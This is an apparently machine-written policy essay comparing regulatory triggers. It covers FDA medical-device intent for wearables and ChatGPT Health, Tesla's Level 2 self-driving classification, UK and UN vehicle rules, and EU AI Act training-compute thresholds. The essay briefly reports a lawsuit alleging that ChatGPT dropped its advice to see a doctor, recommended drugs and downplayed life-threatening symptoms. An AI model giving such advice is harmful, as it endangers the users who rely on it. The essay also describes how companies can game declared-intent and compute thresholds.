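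On 6 January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on wellness products, *General Wellness* (2026). Products that estimate blood pressure with non-invasive sensors could now fall under the lenient policy if their outputs were solely for wellness. WHOOP changed the feature and its labelling. In late June its chief executive, Will Ahmed, announced that the FDA had closed the warning letter. In the closing letter, which SGB Online reprinted, the FDA wrote that it "does not intend to enforce" the device requirements for the product as modified. It limited that assurance to this version and did not concede that the feature had never been a device.

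The case supports two different conclusions about objective intent. WHOOP's disclaimers did not prevent the FDA from intervening, and the company eventually changed its product. But WHOOP never had to obtain authorisation, and a stated wellness purpose, subject to conditions, again helps keep the feature outside the FDA's requirements.

### What the January guidance changed

A product can avoid FDA device regulation in two ways. Congress removed some software from the definition of a device, so the FDA cannot regulate it as one. For some other products, the FDA uses *enforcement discretion*, meaning it chooses not to apply requirements that may legally exist. The wellness guidance covers both situations, and under it the FDA does not intend to examine whether a low-risk wellness product is a device.

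The law firm Covington explains in *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) that all the revisions concern products with sensors, particularly wearables. A product that estimates a measurement such as blood pressure or blood glucose can qualify as a general wellness product only if it is non-invasive and does not replace an authorised device or guide medical treatment. If its values mimic clinical ones, the manufacturer must have validated them. References to diagnostic thresholds disqualify a product, and so do claims of "medical grade" accuracy, which WHOOP's website had made. A product may suggest seeing a health professional about an unusual reading as long as it doesn't name a disease or call the reading abnormal.

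Several of these conditions concern what the product does, so a company can't satisfy them by rewriting its terms. But the danger the FDA described in July 2025 arises when people trust a wrong number, which they may do even without a "medical-grade" label. The validation requirement addresses that danger more directly, though it lets manufacturers do their own testing, and no regulator has to see the results before the product goes on sale. The FDA cautions that being covered by the policy does not establish that a product is safe or effective.

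A second guidance document concerns *clinical decision support*, software that helps health professionals make decisions about patients. The FDA revised it on 6 January and replaced it with FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), dated 29 January. The Cures Act excludes such software from the device definition if it meets all four of these criteria:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart trace.
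- It displays or analyses medical information, such as patient records or clinical studies.
- It supports a health professional's decision about care.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation independently, without relying primarily on the software.

These criteria combine all the triggers in this comparison. The law is worded in terms of what the software is "intended" to do, but the first criterion depends on the software's function, the third on who uses it, and the fourth on whether the user can check its reasoning.

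In its revised guidance on clinical decision support software, the FDA deleted its earlier view that software producing a risk score could not qualify for exclusion from the definition of a device, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Key Guidance Updates for Digital Health and Wellness*. A hospital program that estimates a patient's risk of a complication is therefore more likely to be excluded, if it meets the other criteria. Commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as cutting unnecessary regulation, but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) found that it left many existing policies intact and was not a fundamental deregulatory shift. Software that advises patients or their carers is still generally a device because the exclusion covers only support for professionals, according to the training provider CITI Program.

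### Is ChatGPT Health a medical device?

The day after the FDA issued both documents, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Unveils ChatGPT Health to Review Test Results, Diets* (2026) reports that users can connect their medical records and wearables to it, and use it to analyse test results and prepare for appointments. In its announcement, OpenAI said the product supports medical care and is "not intended for diagnosis or treatment".

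Quincy Martin and Alex Peile argue in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* that this disclaimer should fail. The FDA may consider any relevant source, including OpenAI's knowledge of how people use its products, and OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. If the company builds no safeguard against requests for a diagnosis, Martin and Peile count that absence as a design feature. One function with a medical purpose is enough to give the FDA authority, even if the rest of the product concerns diet and exercise.

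The point about knowledge is sound but limited. The protection for authorised devices doesn't apply, because ChatGPT Health has no authorisation and most of its users are not health care providers. But under 21 CFR 801.4 knowledge of a use *may* show intent, so a court could still weigh that knowledge against the disclaimer. The argument about missing safeguards is weaker. In the FDA's examples, the maker had given the product a particular feature, such as a stent's size. If failing to block a use counted as designing for it, almost any general-purpose chatbot would be a medical device, and so would much other software.

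The features OpenAI built are better evidence of intended use. A product that reads someone's medical records and explains their test results has features chosen for health questions, and explaining an abnormal result can come very close to diagnosis. Under the reasoning in the WHOOP letter, the FDA could call that function inherently associated with disease. Neither of the Cures Act's exclusions fits it well, because test results are related to disease and the user is a patient. Ordinary ChatGPT is a harder case because medical advice is only one of the many things it can produce.

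The argument against device status rests on the text of the law, which requires a medical purpose. The law firm Mintz (2023) emphasised this requirement in an early analysis of chatbots. OpenAI can say that it offers information to help people talk to their doctors, as books and search engines do. The legal scholar Sara Gerke told The Verge that the manufacturer's stated use is a key factor in classification, so companies that disclaim medical use will largely escape oversight even if people use their tools medically. The evidence since January supports her description of how regulators behave.

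When the guidance came out, MeriTalk's *FDA Issues AI Guidance for Wearables, Decision Support Tools* quoted Makary as saying of tools that provide information "like ChatGPT or Google", "We're not going to outrun that lion." In Fox Business' *FDA commissioner says non-medical-grade wearable data exempt from regulation*, he named claims of medical-grade quality as the only stipulation. That is close to the claims-only test the FDA rejected in 2021. A television interview doesn't amend a regulation, but companies can infer from it what the regulator is likely to do.

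Private lawsuits could test the disclaimers sooner. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* describes a suit by a user who nearly died from a blood clot in the lung. He alleges that ChatGPT first told him to see a doctor, but later dropped that advice, recommended specific drugs and played down his symptoms. The claims are for negligence and the unauthorised practice of medicine, so a court could decide them without ruling on whether ChatGPT is a medical device. If the allegations are true, a chatbot can contradict its disclaimer during a long exchange.

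### The FDA's position in late 2026

On August 18, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices that proposes assessing risk on two scales. The first runs from software that only informs to software that acts autonomously (Adrienne Lenz, *Regulating a Moving Target*, 2026), and the second measures the consequences of a wrong output. A tool that explains a medical term would score low on both scales, while one that changes an insulin dose unsupervised would score high on both.

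These scales could determine how much evidence a device needs, but not whether a product is a device. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) identifies this as the unanswered threshold question. The scales would not apply to a chatbot whose maker successfully disclaims medical use, however autonomous the chatbot is or however serious its mistakes. The FDA is therefore considering using capability and context to set obligations, while leaving intent as the trigger.

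The FDA's page *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that hundreds of patients, providers and companies had sent comments by early November. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the largest American business federation, supported the two scales in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but asked the FDA not to apply the word "device" to software outside the legal definition. By contrast, patient advocate Luis Gil Abinader of the nonprofit Generation Patient told MedTech Dive that he would like greater oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health.

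Commercial chatbots stay outside the FDA's oversight in practice. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in September that the agency had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none with generative AI. Yet in July the FDA had cleared an app from UpDoc that uses a language model to talk to patients. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model handles the conversation while a fixed algorithm calculates the drug dose, so the FDA may not count the app as a generative AI device.

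UpDoc accepted regulation and confined its model to a narrow role, whereas a company that disclaims medical use can offer a model that discusses almost any illness without review. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools were "dancing around the FDA-regulated space" by sticking to functions such as administrative work. Some of those tools are probably harmless, and avoiding a risky function is a legitimate way to avoid regulation. But the current intended-use test can place a heavier regulatory burden on the narrower product.

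### Who decides when intent is objective

An objective test fixes one defect of declared intent by letting a regulator prove that a declaration is false. Courts have accepted such proof for products as different as gloves and laughing gas. The test works best for products with few plausible uses. There is evidence of almost every use of a general-purpose model, so someone has to decide which uses matter.

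In practice that is usually the agency. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA's refusal to act against drugs used in executions, the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. So although Martin and Peile believe the FDA should have to act on ChatGPT Health, a patient group or any other member of the public would struggle to make it do so in court. Companies, however, can challenge the agency for regulating too much.

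The earlier condition for gaming, *c* + *p* × *F* < *K*, shows how enforcement affects companies. Suppose, with invented figures, that authorisation would cost a company $500,000, a disclaimer and new marketing would cost $50,000, and FDA action would cost it $5 million in penalties and lost sales. The company can then expect to save money by using the disclaimer if the chance of FDA action is below 9%. An objective test can raise that chance by making cases easier to win, but an announcement that the FDA won't pursue a type of product reduces it to almost zero.

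Regulators need some discretion because a definition broad enough to catch disguised medical products will also catch many harmless ones, and enforcing it everywhere would produce many false alarms. When the conditions for discretion are published, as they are for wearables, companies can at least see what to change. But the FDA can rewrite its guidance without asking Congress, and it changed its view of blood pressure estimates within six months while the statute and 21 CFR 801.4 stayed the same.

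Treating providers' knowledge as evidence of intent can also discourage them from studying how customers use their products. If the EU used the American test in Case A, usage records showing that employers rank applicants with the office assistant could help prove the provider's intent, so the provider would have a reason not to keep them. A law could reduce that incentive by requiring providers to monitor use, but the duty would have to apply before anyone had established the product's intended use.

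## Declared automation levels in vehicle law

Car makers describe the purpose of their driving software with a number from 0 to 5. The numbers come from *J3016* (2021), a set of definitions by SAE International, an association of engineers. The document is not intended as a safety standard and imposes no requirements. But American regulators use its levels to decide which vehicles need a permit, so a manufacturer's choice of number can determine which rules apply.

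### Levels and operating domains

The levels divide the work of driving between the person and the car. That work includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. The levels also set who handles the *fallback*, which means dealing with a failure or conditions beyond the system's limits.

| Level | Name | What the feature does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|---|
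| 0 | No driving automation | At most warns or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over when the car asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | Does all the driving in set conditions, including the fallback | Need not take over |
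| 5 | Full driving automation | Does all the driving wherever a typical skilled driver could | Need not take over |

Software at Levels 3 to 5 is an *automated driving system*, because it does all the driving while it is on. Regulators usually call Levels 1 and 2 driver assistance.

A level means little without the *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the manufacturer designed a feature to work, such as road type, weather, time of day and speed. One of SAE International's examples is a vehicle that drives itself only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour. A Level 2 car might cope with far more roads than this higher-level vehicle, so a higher level doesn't mean better software. The manufacturer defines the domain, according to the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium's *AVSC Best Practice for Describing an Operational Design Domain* (2020).

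The manufacturer normally chooses the level too. SAE International says levels are "assigned, rather than measured", because no practical set of tests could establish one conclusively. A car that drives 1,000 miles without anyone touching the wheel might be a Level 4 car, or it might be a Level 2 car that happened to need no correction, even though its designers still expected the driver to catch its mistakes. The driver needs to know what the designers intended before looking away.

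Events on the road therefore don't automatically change the level. Someone who falls asleep in a Level 3 car is still formally the person who must take over when the car prompts them. But design intent can also count against a manufacturer. The level follows the intended production version, even during testing, so SAE International considers it wrong to call a Level 4 feature Level 2 merely because a test driver has to supervise it.

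### What a Level 2 label avoids

A 2016 US Department of Transportation policy made manufacturers responsible for determining the automation level of their own test and production vehicles. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, would review their choices and advise them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*. Advice is a weak check on a manufacturer that has a reason to declare a lower level.

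New rules from the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), *Order to Adopt Article 3.7 Regulations*, define an automated driving feature as one that operates at Level 3, 4 or 5 of J3016 within a prescribed operational design domain. Companies need state permits to test or deploy vehicles with such features on public roads, and must report to the DMV. A Level 2 feature is outside the definition, so these requirements don't apply to it.

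Two cars could therefore drive down the same street with similar software and an attentive person behind each wheel, and only one would need a permit. It would need one because its manufacturer eventually intends it to drive without that person.

### What Tesla told California

Tesla sells software called Full Self-Driving (FSD), which steers, brakes and makes turns on ordinary streets while the driver supervises. In December 2020, when a small group of customers was trying out the city-street version, Tesla lawyer Eric Williams sent the DMV a letter about it. Neither FSD nor Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver assistance package, was an autonomous system, according to the letter as quoted by Carscoops, a car news site. In passages quoted by The Deep Dive, a Canadian news site, Williams wrote that Tesla did not expect improvements that would make the software responsible for all of the driving,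 so the final release would also be Level 2.

That forecast mattered because a vehicle's automation level depends on the version the manufacturer intends to produce. If Tesla had been aiming for Level 4, its customers would have been acting as test drivers, and Tesla would have needed a testing permit.

Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, was making a different forecast in public. The California DMV (2021) discussed the feature with Tesla on 9 March 2021, and its notes later became public. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (2021), a Tesla engineer's account did not match Musk's claims, and Tesla couldn't say whether the software was improving fast enough to reach Level 5 by the end of the year. In April the DMV wrote to Tesla, encouraging it to communicate clearly.

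The engineer's account supports the Level 2 label as a description of the software in 2021. It gives less support to the claim that the final release would also be Level 2, since a company that hopes to reach Level 5 by December is unlikely to expect to stay at Level 2. Tesla could answer that J3016 assigns levels to features, and that a driverless product would be a different feature from the one in the letter.

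Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who studies automated vehicle safety, called the result the "Level 2 loophole" on his blog, Safe Autonomy, in 2021. He accused the industry of promoting J3016 as a basis for safety rules and of using the Level 2 label to put test vehicles on public roads without oversight. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, William Widen, a law professor at the University of Miami, and Koopman argue that states should have treated the test version as Level 3 or 4. Under that classification, Tesla broke the law by using selected customers as testers on public highways.

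In a 2021 essay for Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society, Bryant Walker Smith, another law professor, agreed with Tesla that FSD functioned as driver assistance, since it clearly needed an attentive driver. But he considered it an automated driving system by aspiration, because its name described Tesla's goal and the word "beta" described its stage of development. He concluded that California's testing rules should apply.

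Smith's argument is the easiest to reconcile with J3016. Widen and Koopman rely partly on what the software could do, which doesn't determine the level. Koopman's evidence also included a video of a Tesla turning into oncoming traffic, and a car that does that needs supervision. But if the level depends on the intended product, the product's name and Musk's forecasts are evidence of Level 4 or 5. A regulator with the FDA's objective intent test could have weighed that evidence against the lawyer's letter.

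Koopman would avoid the argument about levels by leaving finished features of the cruise-control type to ordinary vehicle regulation and regulating test vehicles under SAE J3018, a separate document on safe road testing. This addresses the danger more directly, because in 2021 the danger came from customers using unfinished software without a test driver's training. However, it is hard to decide when testing ends. Tesla has since replaced "Beta" with "Supervised" in the product's name, and software that changes with every update has no obvious final version.

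### The marketing case

In November 2023 the California DMV filed accusations against Tesla's licences to make and sell cars in the state over the company's advertising. It objected to the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and to a statement that Tesla had designed the system for trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat".

Tesla's lawyers replied at a June 2024 hearing that numerous disclosures told drivers they must actively supervise the features, according to Claims Journal, an insurance trade publication. They also argued that "capability" referred to the future, when software updates would let the cars drive themselves. This second argument is hard to reconcile with the 2020 letter, in which Tesla told the same agency that the final release would still be driver assistance. Both statements can be true only if the self-driving update was to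 be a separate feature.

The judge let the case proceed and ruled against Tesla after a five-day hearing in July 2025. The judge wrote that the company's use of "Autopilot" followed a tradition of "intentionally using ambiguity to mislead consumers", as quoted in Electrek's *Tesla avoids 30-day California sales suspension after dropping misleading Autopilot marketing* (2026), and proposed suspending Tesla's manufacturing and dealer licences for 30 days. The California DMV adopted the findings on 16 December 2025 but softened the penalty, according to its *DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law* (2025). It permanently stayed the manufacturing suspension and gave Tesla 60 days to deal with "Autopilot" before the dealer suspension would begin.

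Tesla had already switched to the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". It then dropped "Autopilot" from its California marketing, and on 17 February 2026 the California DMV confirmed in *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) that there would be no suspension. Tesla still wants the ruling overturned. KFI AM 640's *Tesla Sues California DMV Over Self-Driving Ad Dispute* (2026) reports that Tesla's lawyers, in a court filing dated 13 February, called the decision "factually wrong" and denied that customers had been misled.

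The DMV's victory also strengthened Tesla's claim to the Level 2 label. The agency found the advertising false because the cars could not operate as autonomous vehicles, either when Tesla published it or in 2025. The remedy was more accurate wording, and "Supervised" best supports a driver assistance classification. The change gave customers a clearer description but left FSD outside the permit rules.

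In October 2026 a federal appeals court ruled that drivers could not proceed as a class against Tesla over its self-driving claims, because there was no proof that they had all seen the same statement on the company's website, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

### Tesla's labels in late 2026

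Tesla's FSD (Supervised) was still a Level 2 system in August 2026, although some owners used it for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026). Those owners remain legally responsible for the driving, and the system's label has not changed, even though their practical role is much smaller.

Tesla now calls "Full Self-Driving" "Tesla Assisted Driving" in Europe but has kept the old name in America. Lambert (2026) reported in October, in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, that Tesla made the change after Germany called the old name misleading.

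Tesla also has a vehicle whose automation could not plausibly be called driver assistance. The two-seat Cybercab has no steering wheel or pedals and is carrying passengers in some US cities, according to AFP's *Tesla opens Cybercab sales to 'select customers'* (2026). Nobody inside could take over the steering. As with a locked function in a medical device, the design is better evidence of intent than the company's words.

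### Crash reports that depend on use

NHTSA's crash reporting rule makes the choice between Level 2 and Level 4 much less important. The rule, called the Standing General Order, requires manufacturers and operators to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or Level 2 driver assistance was in use at the time of the crash or within the 30 seconds before. Under the version in effect since 16 June 2025, companies must report a crash within five days of learning of it if someone died or went to hospital for treatment, an airbag deployed, or the car struck a vulnerable road user such as a pedestrian.

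Without the 30-second window, a system that handed back control one second before impact would not count as in use.

A Level 2 label therefore doesn't exempt a fatal crash. In a recent example, a Tesla crossed a median on Route 55 and killed Phillip Eastman. Tesla's data showed that driver assistance was engaged, according to *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026), but redactions limited what the public could learn from the data.

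The declared level still affects crash statistics. NHTSA found that companies had reported some Level 2 systems as automated driving systems and some automated driving systems as Level 2, and it is working with them to correct the records. These errors make comparisons between the two groups unreliable, but the agency does know about the crashes.

The order's main limitation is that it takes effect after a crash, whereas a California permit comes before the car is on the road. NHTSA can also investigate safety defects at any automation level, so it doesn't have to settle how a system is classified first. In one such investigation, it described FSD as a "partial automation system" and demanded information about every version, both "Beta" and "Supervised".

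### A self-driving test decided by the state

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* gives the final decision to the Secretary of State, a government minister, rather than the manufacturer. The minister may authorise a vehicle that satisfies a *self-driving test*. To pass, the vehicle must have been designed or adapted with the intention that a feature will let it travel autonomously, and it must be capable of doing so safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously when its equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately.

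The minister applies the test to particular locations and circumstances, which the authorisation must list, so a car could pass on motorways but fail in towns. Unlike under J3016, performance also matters after approval. The minister can suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicle commits a traffic infraction or no longer satisfies the test in all the listed locations and circumstances.

Intent is still half of the test, so a company that designs its feature for constant supervision fails it and stays under ordinary vehicle law. But many companies will want authorisation, because it lets people stop watching the road. The capability half of the test stops companies from overstating what their features can do, but not from understating it, which was the critics' complaint about Tesla.

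Parliament dealt with part of that problem through marketing offences. Regulations that the government laid on 7 July 2026 reserve terms such as "self-driving", "driverless" and "autonomous" for vehicles that the state has authorised or listed as able to drive themselves (Connected Automated Driving, *New regulation to protect terms used to describe self-driving vehicles*, 2026). They take effect on 7 January 2027 (Simmons & Simmons, *Key Updates to the UK's Self-Driving Regime*). A broader offence, described in a UK government consultation paper, covers any commercial communication likely to confuse users into thinking that an unauthorised vehicle can travel autonomously, even if it avoids the reserved words.

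A company that prefers the driver assistance rules must therefore avoid describing its cars as self-driving. Using the name "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)" to sell an unauthorised car in Britain would probably be an offence from January. After making its accusations, California's DMV took two years to decide that Tesla's names were misleading. A list of reserved words should make such decisions quicker, because the authorities can start by checking whether a company used a listed word.

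It is not yet known how well the self-driving test works, because the authorisation provisions were still not in force in June 2026. The minister can't use them until a statement of safety principles takes effect. Those principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

### The UN safety case

The UN's forum for vehicle rules adopted its first two regulations for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One is a UN Regulation for countries that approve vehicle types before sale. The other is a Global Technical Regulation that countries with different systems, including the United States, can write into their own law.

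Both rest on a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) explains that the drafters of the January draft chose this over a single numerical pass mark. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the proposed technical regulation requires manufacturers to run a safety management system, test the vehicle in simulation, on a track and on real roads, show that it can safely do all the driving, and keep monitoring it after launch. A company could tune its software for one known test, but would find it harder to do so for all of this evidence.

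ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) gave late July 2026 as the date the regulations would enter into force. That would be unusually fast for a UN Regulation, since the UN's earlier rule on automated lane keeping was adopted in June 2020 and took effect the following January. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, called the texts a beginning and warned against treating them as definitive validation of the technology.

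The safety case is an obligation, and the trigger is still whether the system does all the driving. A manufacturer that calls its product driver assistance doesn't need to write one under these rules. In the EU, however, that product can need its own approval. Member states may vote on Tesla Assisted Driving as early as 15 December, according to a *Q&A* (2026) from the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road safety group. A manufacturer gains less by calling its product driver assistance when both driver assistance and fully automated systems have to pass a review.

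### Systems without an operating domain

A general-purpose AI model has no operational design domain. The nearest equivalent among vehicles is a Level 5 car, which has an unlimited domain under the international standard in iTeh Standards' *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems*, but even that car only drives. The office assistant in Case A can rank applicants, draft contracts and summarise medical letters, and its provider can't list every condition in which it should work.

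The British method of approving a capability for stated circumstances could still apply to a particular task. A regulator could check whether the assistant ranks applicants for certain kinds of post accurately and fairly without human review, and authorise only that use. It would have to repeat the check for each new task. The method helps much less in Case B, where an attacker can use the model's hacking ability outside the approved circumstances.

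NHTSA's reporting trigger does not depend on an operating domain. A similar AI rule could require a provider or deployer to report a serious incident whenever a model was in use shortly before it, however the model was marketed. Such a rule is easier to apply to cars, because they carry equipment that records what was switched on and crashes are hard to overlook. In Case A the harm could easily go unnoticed, and in Case B a company may notice the damage from a break-in without learning which model the attacker used.

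AI rules could easily copy vehicle law's reserved marketing terms. These could stop a provider from marketing a product as an "autonomous recruiter" while telling regulators that it is office software. They would not affect the developer in Case B, whose advertising never mentions hacking.

A safety case can also cover a general-purpose model, because it doesn't depend on one agreed measurement. A car maker argues that its vehicle drives safely within a stated domain. The developer in Case B would instead have to argue about stated harms, for example that its safeguards keep criminals from getting substantial help with break-ins. The safety case wouldn't cover any harm the developer left out.

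The levels are the least promising part of vehicle law for AI rules to borrow. "Level 2" and "human in the loop" both describe the role a person is supposed to have. An employer who approves a ranking of 400 applicants in ten minutes has a human in the loop, much as a driver asleep in a Level 3 car is still responsible for taking over. A rule that treats supervised systems more lightly would need evidence of the supervision, such as how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they change the result.

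## Training compute as a substitute for capability

A car's automation level depends on what its manufacturer intends. Lawmakers who don't want to rely on intent can base rules on what a system can do, but a general-purpose model has too many capabilities to list in a statute. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) reject a precise list of capabilities as unfeasible and instead use training compute, measured in operations. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect proxy, and chose it partly because providers can estimate it fairly easily.

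### How to estimate training compute

A language model makes its predictions with *parameters*, which are numbers that training adjusts. It reads text as *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. For each token of training text, the computer first runs the model to get a prediction, which takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition). Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes roughly

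*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

operations, where *C* is the training compute in FLOP.

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, after training its 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13), or about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, almost four times the EU threshold of 10^25. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week at full speed. Reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 A100s, and more in practice because no training run keeps its chips at full speed.

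The formula works for dense models, in which every parameter helps to process every token. A provider can also estimate compute from the hardware, by multiplying the number of chips by their running time, their top speed and the share of that speed they reach. The European Commission accepts any method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. With that margin, nobody can be confident which side of the legal threshold a model close to it falls on. A provider that reports 9 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.17 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

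### The presumption at 10^25

Article 51 of the AI Act classifies a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Compute serves only as evidence of these capabilities, which the Act presumes a model has once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold as posing systemic risk.

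A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing the compute threshold or learning that it will. Because developers plan their computing resources in advance, the Commission expects them to estimate training compute before the main training run starts and to notify it then if the estimate exceeds the threshold. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep counting compute throughout the model's life.

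The provider can use the same notification to rebut the presumption. It carries the burden of proof and can submit actual or forecast test scores and details of the model's design. Safeguards such as refusing dangerous requests don't rebut the presumption, because the Commission regards them as managing a risk the model still poses, which the law already requires. The duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments, and end only when it tells the provider that it has accepted them. If the facts later change substantially, the provider must notify the Commission again.

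Rebuttal should get easier for a given model as time passes, because "most advanced" is a relative standard, as the Commission confirms. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP could have been among the most advanced in 2023 and quite ordinary by 2026. The Act's fixed compute threshold therefore becomes worse evidence that a model is among the most advanced every year that it stays the same. The provider of an ordinary model above the threshold still has to file the paperwork and comply in the meantime.

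### The 10^23 indicator and modified models

A lower figure helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The European Commission normally treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The consultation draft set the figure at 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. The Commission raised it after deciding that its examples of smaller models came from academic and nonprofit research and did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

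A model's actual abilities override this indicator. A speech transcription model trained with 10^24 FLOP meets the indicator because it produces text, but the Commission doesn't consider it general-purpose if it can only transcribe. A model below 10^23 can, in exceptional cases, count as general-purpose if it competently performs a wide range of tasks. The duties at this level are comparatively light and include documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

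Many companies build on someone else's model instead of training their own. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Llama 3.1 405B, a third is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company could retrain Llama with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below that threshold, although the Act would presume that a new model trained with the same compute posed systemic risk.

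The Commission chose a relative figure because adding the same data to a larger model takes more compute. This is fair to companies that modify small models, but it assumes that a modification's effect depends on its share of the total compute, and the evidence for that is poor. Heim and Koessler write that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model, usually takes around 1% of the compute of the main run. They also cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after the main run can add as much ability as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. A company could therefore make a model much better at one dangerous task while staying far below the one-third threshold.

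### Compute as a first filter

Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, both then at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, make the most detailed case for these thresholds. Their argument starts from *scaling laws*, the finding that a model's *loss*, or error in predicting text, falls predictably as training compute rises. Lower loss tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, because people can misuse a more capable model and will rely on it more. Developers also know early how much compute they will use, and the company that rents out the chips can check the figure without seeing how the model works. Since compute costs money, a threshold also spares small developers.

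Heim and Koessler call training compute a crude proxy for capability and an even cruder one for large-scale harm. They propose that regulators use it as an initial filter to select which models to examine, then use tests to decide which safeguards a model needs. They would allow precautionary safeguards based on compute alone if the developer could drop them once they proved unnecessary. Capability tests and risk estimates are better proxies, but regulators can't apply them easily or early enough to decide whom to look at first.

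They also argue that compute is hard to game, because a developer that uses less of it generally gets a weaker and less risky model. This argument is strong for developers planning runs far above the threshold, but weak for those just above it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that ten times the compute lowers loss by 10%. A developer that trims a planned run from 1.1 × 10^25 to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP escapes the presumption, and its loss is only about 0.5% higher. A developer planning a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP would have to cut its compute by 98% to do the same, and its loss would be about 20% higher.

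The computer scientist Sara Hooker criticized compute thresholds in 2024, questioning whether compute is a good proxy for risk. She argued that the relationship between the two is uncertain and changes fast, so a threshold written into law could quickly become obsolete. Heim and Koessler reply that Hooker's paper raises some relevant challenges but misjudges what a threshold is for and misdescribes the laws that use one. A threshold used as a filter doesn't have to measure risk precisely if a better test follows.

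That reply deals well with false alarms, since a later test can exempt a harmless model, but it does little about misses, because a model that falls below the compute threshold never reaches the later test. OpenAI's o1-mini, the small model that beat larger rivals at coding and mathematics, is an example. Heim and Koessler accept that some low-compute models could be dangerous and leave them partly to other laws. They also expect the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, which would give regulators time to adjust, and much of their disagreement with Hooker is about that expectation.

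### Better algorithms and OpenAI's falling loss

Better training methods let developers reach the same capability with less compute. Suppose, for illustration, that the compute needed for a given capability halved every year. A model that needed 4 × 10^25 FLOP in 2024 would need 10^25 in 2026 and 5 × 10^24 in 2027. A developer who trained an equally capable model in 2027 would then fall outside the presumption without having tried to avoid it.

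Data that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that progress can be less gradual. The company released the loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis by METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, fits two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

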